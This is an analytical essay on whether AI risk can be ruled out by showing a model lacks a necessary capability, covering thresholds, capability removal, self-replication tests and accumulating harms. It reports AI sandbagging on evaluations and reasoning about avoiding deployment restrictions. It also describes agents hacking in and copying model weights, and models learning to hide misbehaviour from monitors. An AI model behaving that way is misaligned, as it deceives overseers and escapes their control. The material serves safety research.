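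Google DeepMind considers a model an acceptable risk if it is below all of the company's capability thresholds. That is an inability argument about every danger on the company's list, so it depends heavily on what the list includes. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit OpenAI's criteria for severe harm. A very persuasive model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI.

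The difference between "and" and "or" can also matter in court. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI denied this, replying that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

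OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The framework mentions autonomy when it describes the risk, but not next to the safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had concluded that High cyber capability alone would "probably" be enough to require the safeguard.

Requiring both capabilities is reasonable, because a model that hacks well but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to escape control. OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was weak, though, because it had no robust test and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. It also used a looser standard of proof than for hacking, requiring safeguards because it couldn't rule out hacking ability but doing without them because it lacked evidence of autonomy. Yet the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks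 over tens of hours.

### How the argument fails

Sometimes the whole argument depends on one poorly chosen test. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly. Adding up scores can also hide a danger if two moderate skills are much more useful together than apart.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Training a model on correct answers can reveal hidden ability, but this may not work if the examples are poor or the model doesn't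 apply what it learned from them to new questions.

Even an honest evaluation covers only the model and tools that the evaluators had. Users may build better tools later, and a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Users can also combine models. If one company's model can't plan and another's can't hack, both companies can truthfully make an inability argument, but a customer of both has the full set of skills.

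Further training can add a missing skill, or restore one that the developer removed on purpose. OpenAI requires a new assessment when a change, such as allowing outsiders to train the model, makes the old assessment unreliable. Google DeepMind decides whether to reassess an updated model partly based on its general benchmark scores. These scores could fail to show a large improvement in one narrow skill, though the company may also run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

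Finally, the argument stops working once a model gains the missing capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of a system's development until its retirement. For AI, engineers may have to rewrite it very often. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results.

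OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In practice, OpenAI continued the work that met stricter security rules and paused the rest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its safety argument now relied on monitoring, alignment and isolation, all of which it was still strengthening. The monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks a capability should prepare another safety argument before that one fails.

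### No agreed threshold for loss of control

The argument is hardest to make for loss of control, because nobody has agreed where the threshold is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions from research, law and other industries in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus on what the term means. Some researchers think loss of control requires superintelligence, while others think a "sufficiently capable machine" is enough. Definitions also differ on whether a loss that people could reverse counts. Developers can't agree on the minimum capability for loss of control if they disagree about what it is.

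Stix and colleagues leave open which capabilities would have to combine, and at what levels. They recommend managing what people can control today: where they use an AI system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what they permit it to do. A company can limit a system's permissions without first proving what the system can't do.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a model exceeds its developer's thresholds for hacking, persuasion and acquiring resources. The only test it fails is one of long campaigns, in which it has to keep a plan working for several simulated weeks while opponents respond. The developer has set the threshold for this test at 20 percent of campaigns completed, with an alert level at 10 percent to provide a margin.

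At first, the model completes none of 60 campaigns. After the evaluators give it better memory tools and train it on successful examples, it completes three, or 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 14 percent. That is below the threshold, but the test is too small to show that the model is below the alert level. If it had completed 10 of 200 campaigns, also 5 percent, the top of the interval would be 9 percent.

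The threshold may be too high as well. Even a 5 percent success rate is dangerous if the model can keep trying, because only one attempt has to succeed. The developer therefore also needs evidence that people would notice a failed attempt and stop the next one.

| Claim | May the developer make it? |
|---|---|
| This version completed 3 of 60 campaigns with the help we gave it. | Yes. |
| This version is unlikely to carry out a long takeover campaign by itself. | Yes, if the tests resemble real campaigns, it wasn't sandbagging, and people would catch failed attempts. |
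| It is safely below our threshold. | No. Its true success rate could be above the alert level. |
| It can't help people cause a catastrophe. | No. People can do the planning and use its hacking skill. |
| AI can't take over until a model passes this test. | No. People might hand over power gradually, another model might do the planning, or there might be a route nobody has listed. |
| Our next model will be safe for the same reason. | No. The developer has to test it. |

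The developer should apply its safeguards against misuse now, because the model's hacking skill is high enough to require them. It should also monitor the model for misalignment, since the campaign test leaves little margin. The two permitted claims should expire in a few months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or widens its access.

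## Removing one necessary capability on purpose

An inability argument relies on a model happening to lack a necessary capability, but a developer could also remove one on purpose. If a route to catastrophe requires several capabilities together, removing any one of them blocks it. In the date formula, permanently removing a capability sets its arrival date to "never", so only routes that don't need it can still become possible.

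### Four conditions for a good target

To rule out catastrophe by removing one capability, developers need a target that meets four conditions:

1. Every serious route needs it.
2. Developers can separate it from the skills that make AI useful.
3. It is hard for anyone to restore.
4. Every developer able to build a powerful model leaves it out.

A good target has to meet every condition. For example, if a capability is easy to remove but one company keeps it, attackers will use that company's model. The table gives rough judgements for five possible targets.

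| Capability | Do all serious routes need it? | Separable from useful skills? | Hard to restore? | Would every developer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biological weapons | No, only biological attacks | Partly, but it overlaps with medicine | Fairly, unless the user supplies documents | Possibly, since few customers want it |
| Hacking | No, people can grant access | Barely, since repairing software involves finding its flaws | No | Unlikely |
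| Persuasion | No, payment can replace it | No, teaching and selling use it | No | Very unlikely |
| Long-term planning | No, people can plan when they misuse AI | No, long tasks depend on it | Uncertain | Very unlikely |
| Independent goal-seeking | No, misuse doesn't need it | Perhaps | No, a short program can add it | Unlikely |

Biological weapons knowledge meets the last three conditions best, but an AI could take over by other means without it. It may still be the best capability to remove, because withholding a capability makes sense if even one serious route to catastrophe needs it. An autonomous takeover needs independent goal-seeking by definition, but removing that capability would not stop a coup or a terrorist attack.

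### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to delete text about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two keywords related to biological threats. One version deleted every flagged document, a little over 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. Another used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final stage, and kept about half of them. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

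The main test was WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. It is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

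O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed, with 10,000 steps of extra training on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant science. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect good material, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That expense might stop an individual but not a state.

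At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy on the WMDP benchmark fell modestly, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the score fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points above guessing. But the unfiltered model knew very little about these weapons, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know enough to be dangerous. Chen and colleagues left the effect of retraining to future work.

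They also found that an accurate classifier can still filter training data poorly. Of the six methods they tried, a large model with written instructions was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's weapons score went up slightly instead of down.

A filter can also work on single words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Hiding only the medical tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than deleting whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document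 filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are far larger.

### Unlearning and confinement

Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer may discover the problem afterwards. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it can no longer use certain knowledge. A common method, RMU, trains the model to turn its internal representation of dangerous text into noise while leaving its representation of other text unchanged.

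The knowledge usually comes back quickly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge instead of removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It found that retraining easily reverses changes to the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations but leaves changes to the minor ones largely intact, so its method alters both.

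A third approach confines the knowledge to a part of the network that developers can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. It works in three steps:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for biology. Shilov and colleagues used one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer.
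2. Let articles labelled as biology change only the reserved part, and train on some of the other articles with that part switched off.
3. Set the reserved part to zero when training ends.

Confinement tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part starts to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method used 5 to 6 percent more computing.

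*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects, each with its own module, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. A developer can switch the modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. According to AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic, the removal held when researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

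These methods all require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted confinement to existing models. The models contain hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The researchers copied the experts whose use increased most when the model read dangerous text instead of ordinary text, trained the copies to hold the dangerous knowledge, and then deleted the copies. They finished with a light round of RMU to remove any dangerous knowledge that remained.

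The table compares how well the removals survived further training.

| Study | What it removed | After further training | Safeguards added after training, on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology, by filtering documents | Still resisting after 305 million tokens | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, by filtering tokens | Full recovery took 13 times as many tokens as unlearning | Full recovery (RMU) |
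| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, by confinement | Full recovery after 92 million tokens | Full recovery after 13 million (RMU) |
| Jin and colleagues | Biology, by confinement in an existing model | Score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent | Score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent (RMU) |

In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, confinement was no harder to undo than strict filtering, since both lasted for 92 million tokens. Jin and colleagues' result varied between models. On a second model, Intern-S2, the score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 percent, so nearly half of the removed knowledge came back.

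The comparison by Jin and colleagues also favours confinement, because they put the deleted experts back before the further training. They did this so that those experts would absorb any dangerous knowledge, and then deleted them again. This helps a developer who wants to keep improving a model before releasing it. But an attacker who downloads the public version won't have those experts, so new knowledge would go straight into the rest of the network.

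### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that grow back

All these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to reduce a skill, hacking, in a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

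| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 percent |

Without the cuts, hacking skill would have risen by 57 points between the two versions of Kimi, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. If a plan has one such hacking step, the cuts would lower its chance of success by about a tenth. Even that may overstate the protection, because more attempts could make up for the cuts. Each model had three attempts at each task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match the uncut model's three.

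Moonshot did not intend to train its model to hack. According to Maier, the company found that the model's hacking skill grew as it scaled up the later stages of training, and traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks among the practice problems. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. Those tasks probably rebuilt much of the skill, because learning to understand and repair programs also teaches a model a lot about how to break them. Benchmark scores also share a strong general factor, so it is unsurprising that hacking improved along with the model's other skills.

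Another possible explanation is that the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and the cuts applied only to the added training. To distinguish between the two explanations, a developer would have to train a model from scratch without any security material and test how well it could hack. Nobody has published that experiment for a model of this size.

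Still, the contrast with biology makes sense. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A model can't easily work out the result of an experiment that is missing from its training data, but it can find a new flaw in a program by reading the code. Persuasion and planning are probably more like hacking than biology, since models can learn both from almost any text about people pursuing goals.

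A model may eventually recover even missing facts. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* discusses whether confinement will still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. People discovered the dangerous facts, so a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover them. This would probably take longer in biology than in software, because biological discoveries often require laboratory experiments.

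### Bengio's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wants to remove agency instead of a skill. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. That same year, he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea.

The system would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It would average over many theories, weighted by how plausible each is, instead of using only the best one. Suppose someone asks whether an action is safe. A theory with a 95 percent chance of being right implies no danger, and a rival theory with a 5 percent chance implies a 60 percent risk of disaster. The average risk is 0.05 × 60 = 3 percent, whereas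 using only the most plausible theory would give zero.

Bengio and his co-authors hope to use such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail on ordinary AI agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the computer would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. With a limit of 1 percent, it would block the action in the example.

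If the aim is to prevent an autonomous takeover, this is a more promising target than planning, because it would leave the knowledge in place and remove only the system's reason to use it against people. But it has several problems.

Restoring the missing capability could be very easy. A short program could ask the Scientist AI which action would most likely achieve a goal, take that action, and ask again. This would create an agent with all the system's knowledge. A company could prevent this on its own servers, but not after someone had stolen the model. A person with harmful goals could also ask for a plan and follow it, so the proposal still needs safeguards against misuse.

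A predictor might also influence the world without anyone building such a program. If people act on its forecasts, a forecast can cause itself to come true, as a confident prediction of a bank run might. Training that rewarded accuracy could then favour forecasts that steer people. One possible fix is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but this makes its forecasts less useful and harder to check.

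Finally, companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents, because customers want AI that completes long tasks. The guardrail is a reasonable compromise, since a company could keep its agents and add a check. But the check would have to interpret the agent's plans well enough to spot the dangerous ones, and keep improving as agents did.

### Costs and competitors

Removing dangerous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge. When Jin and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model, its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Ten biology and health subjects made up only 15 percent of the test's questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the fall. Filters can also flag harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

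Anthropic considered filtering training data as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided against it, according to an employee who works on preventing misuse. The employee said that removing only weapons-specific text had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to make a real difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company instead relies on classifiers that block dangerous conversations. Critics replied that the employee had not said how good the filter was or how much useful knowledge the models had lost, so it is hard to tell whether a better filter would have worked.

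Removing hacking ability would mainly hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. A developer can reduce this harm by keeping two versions of a model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and confinement could produce both from a single training run. But the developer would still have to protect the full version from theft and decide whom to trust with it.

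One company's restraint also achieves little if others don't follow. By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's model was better at hacking than the released K3.1 Pro. An attacker could download DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's 9.5-point cut lowered the best score among these open models by only 4.8 points. If the leading companies all left hacking out but open-weight developers didn't, the delay might be short. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones and warned that their growing hacking ability creates an irreversible risk of misuse.

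It is hard to find out what AI companies filter from their training data. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are extremely secretive about that data. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. Reflection instead filtered personal data and sexual content for its Beam model in 2026, and left filters for individual harms to future models. Interest may be growing, since AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the removable modules as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

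Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with the abstracts of the scientific papers that contained the answers, and the models did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts this way. But it stopped working after retraining, and no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents at once.

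They point out that a person could find the same information with a search engine and no AI, so the model adds less. That is true of a single fact, but an AI agent can read hundreds of papers, combine their findings and apply the result to the user's problem. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers can at least control what the model reads, for instance by giving only approved biologists access to a library of sensitive papers. But people who download an open-weight model can connect it to any library.

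## Assessing the damage an incomplete set of skills can do

A model that lacks one dangerous skill, by design or by chance, still has its other skills. The gating argument rules out only the outcomes that need the missing skill, and AI can do enormous harm without causing extinction or taking over.

### A scale of harm

Several laws set thresholds for serious harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the European definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold, defining "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying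 out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. New York originally set its threshold at 100 people but later lowered it to California's level, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A permanent loss of control to AI that left people alive wouldn't meet the second definition, although many researchers would call it existential.

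The table gives rough judgements of what an AI could lack at each level.

| Level | Threshold | What the AI can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | One death, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure (EU) | Every dangerous skill, because a malfunction is enough |
| Mass-casualty incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage (California) | All but one skill, such as hacking, if people supply the rest |
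| Mass death | Ten million deaths (Sotala) | Persuasion, making money and goals of its own, if people supply the means |
| Global catastrophe | A serious setback to civilisation worldwide (US) | The ability to hold power or keep running afterwards |
| Permanent loss of human control | None agreed | Very little in a hostile takeover, but hacking and deception if people hand over power willingly |

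Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe is 200,000 times as high as California's, so the claim that AI can't yet cause a catastrophe could easily be true by Sotala's definition and false by California's.

At the lower levels, a missing skill can itself cause the harm. Chin distinguishes hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people don't want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A model that orders drugs for a hospital and confuses milligrams with micrograms could kill patients. The gating argument covers only hazards of competence.

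### An attack on infrastructure

To shut down an electricity grid, an attacker has to get into a power company's network, reach the computers that control the equipment, and do lasting damage. AI has become very good at the first step. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first successes on expert-level cyber tasks to 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI's best models could get through the institute's hardest simulated network without help.

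An AI system with an incomplete set of skills would probably fail to make the damage last. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Suppose an attacker disables 10 substations a day and repair crews fix 15 percent of the broken ones each day. The number out of service levels off at 10 / 0.15, or about 67. If a lasting collapse requires 300 broken substations at once, the attacker has to disable 45 a day and keep finding new ways in as engineers close the old ones. That requires planning against opponents who respond. No published test has shown that AI can sustain such planning for months, though a hostile state using the system could do the planning itself.

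Reaching California's threshold is much easier. NotPetya, malware that spread by itself in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. The program had no intelligence, and the people who released it supplied the intent, the planning and the methods of attack.

### An engineered outbreak

A pathogen that spreads between people needs no further help after its release. An AI that can't earn money, hide or carry out a long campaign could therefore still contribute to millions of deaths if it helped someone through the stages before release.

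AI is furthest ahead in design and written advice. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reports that Stanford researchers used AI to create new viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*, though a virus that targets humans would be many steps harder. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as they were with only the internet.

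The project is most likely to stall at the laboratory work. In the Active Site trial, novices did no better on the core laboratory tasks with AI than without it. That barrier wouldn't stop a state programme with trained staff.

Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, told Axios that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. A former US health official told Axios that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of making experiments work. If AI doesn't also teach them to contain what they make, that missing skill adds to the danger.

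### AI systems that copy themselves and earn money

An AI might also be able to copy itself onto many computers and fund itself without being able to seize power. It could commit fraud or attack networks for years, and people would have to find every copy to stop it.

To replicate by itself, an AI system has to obtain computers, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start a copy, and keep it running. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities separately with 86 tasks. Models from early 2025 could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can might still fail to combine them.

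Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The table shows how far the agents got, excluding runs in which they refused.

| Model | Took control of the computer | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
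|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100 percent | 22 percent | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100 percent | 86 percent | 16 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97 percent | 97 percent | 81 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58 percent | 56 percent | 33 percent |

Self-replication is a small example of a task with a gating capability. Opus 4 broke in every time but usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but seldom got the copy working. Within nine months of Opus 4's release, Anthropic had a model that completed every step in four out of five runs. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction.

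These tests were much easier than spreading in the real world. Each computer had one simple flaw, no defences, and a chip powerful enough to run the model, and the agents knew where to find it. Claude's weights are secret, so the Claude models copied a Qwen model instead of themselves. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding suitable computers, which they didn't test. The agents were also following instructions, and according to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

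*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed pointed in opposite directions. But the paper covered only models available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement in the table.

The shortage of suitable computers may not last. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could soon copy itself and spread beyond data centres (Euronews, *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own*, 2026). Small models could spread through insecure household devices, although current ones are still unreliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026). Bonifacic calls the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). Ordinary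 malware has copied itself for decades, but an AI could also look for a new way in when the old one stopped working.

Whether the copies multiply depends on how many new ones each makes, on average, before people remove it. If that number, b, is below 1, the copies eventually die out, after an average total of 1 / (1 − b), counting the original. A system that gets one try per copy and succeeds a third of the time would produce an average of 1.5 copies in total. With ten tries per copy, b is 3.3, and the population grows until targets run out or defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. In the tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

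An AI system that can rent computers doesn't need to hack into them. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so each copy has to bring in at least that much. The chatbot Truth Terminal received far more than this in donations. Identity checks may stop an AI from opening an account, but a person can open one for it. It would be harder for the system to survive once governments, banks and cloud companies all tried to remove it, though they might never try if it attracted little attention.

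### Small harms that add up

Each of these cases has one main cause, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe with many causes. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, smaller disruptions interact and weaken institutions over years, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive view, in which a superintelligent AI causes one sudden disaster.

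Her example takes place in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Different AI systems cause these harms, and none of them plans the collapse.

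Accumulating harms challenge the gating argument, because they can lead to catastrophe without any system acquiring all the skills. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, AI-related harms remove 8 points a year, and people restore 5. After 20 years, resilience has fallen to 40 points, so a 40-point shock that the society could have survived at first would now destroy it, even if AI never improved in that time. If people restored 8 points a year, resilience would stay at 100 and the society could still survive the shock.

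But Kasirzadeh's example requires more AI skill than her general argument suggests. A blackout across three continents is not a modest shock, and an AI that could cause one would be dangerous to a healthy society too. Her scenario also includes private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens.

It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted the whole world. That shows how quickly harm can spread, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that recovery from a larger crisis would be impossible. She answers another objection, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by saying that researchers could monitor for early warning signs, though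 she accepts that they don't yet know how the feedback loops interact.

Even with these weaknesses, the accumulative view refutes the claim that AI can't contribute to a catastrophe until one system has every necessary skill. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that a deliberate takeover needs several skills, though weakened institutions would lower the level of skill required. The accumulative route also requires that harm outpace repair, that a shock occur, and that recovery fail. Tests of AI models can't show whether a society meets these conditions. SB 53 wouldn't cover the slow erosion either, because it counts only damage from a single incident.

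### Weakest links in the defence

A government's response to an AI crisis can also fail because it lacks one capability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, listed 65 capabilities that a government might need, such as cutting off access to a model or acting jointly with other countries. They then wrote scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats. For each scenario, they judged which capabilities were indispensable, meaning they would help and had no realistic substitute.

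The loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, while biological scenarios required few. If a government has a 90 percent chance of having each of 12 capabilities ready, it has only a 28 percent chance of having all 12, assuming the chances are independent. At 99 percent each, the chance of having all 12 is 89 percent.

The study is a pilot, and Mengesha and colleagues give its numbers little weight. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves rather than asking a panel of experts. Twelve is the highest count for any scenario, and scenarios of the same type varied a lot. A partial response may also be worth more than the all-or-nothing rule implies, since a government that can't shut down every copy of an AI could still protect its hospitals.

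Still, the government's defence against an AI with incomplete skills might also be incomplete. Suppose an attack has four steps that each work half the time, which gives it a 6.25 percent chance of success, and it causes a catastrophe only if the government's response also fails. If the response needs 12 capabilities and each works 90 percent of the time, the risk of catastrophe per attempt is 4.5 percent. If each works 99 percent of the time, the risk falls to 0.7 percent, even though the AI is as capable as before.

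Mengesha and colleagues judged that a government would usually have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. They suggest starting with two cheap measures: deciding which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

### Whether failed attempts would serve as warnings

AI systems with an incomplete set of skills have already caused some alarm. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, runaway AI agents got onto the internet and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there. A real incident can be more convincing than a test. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found none that gave strong evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory, and they doubt that researchers could responsibly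 run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. A failed attempt also shows defenders which steps an AI can already carry out.

How many failures people see depends on when systems try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p) / p. That is 99 failures at 1 percent, but only one at 50 percent. People also have to recognise a failure for what it is, instead of dismissing it as a software bug or an ordinary crime. If they recognise a share d of the failures, the chance that an attempt succeeds before they have had any warning is:

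p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | No warning, if people recognise every failure | No warning, if people recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 53 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 91 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |

Reckless systems and impatient criminals would tend to be near the top of the table, and an AI that waits until it is likely to win would be near the bottom. A long series of clumsy failures is therefore weak evidence about whether a more careful system is waiting.

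Developers may also remove the warning signs without removing the danger. If a company trains a model to stop all the misbehaviour its monitors catch, the model could learn to behave well, or it could keep only the misbehaviour the monitors miss.

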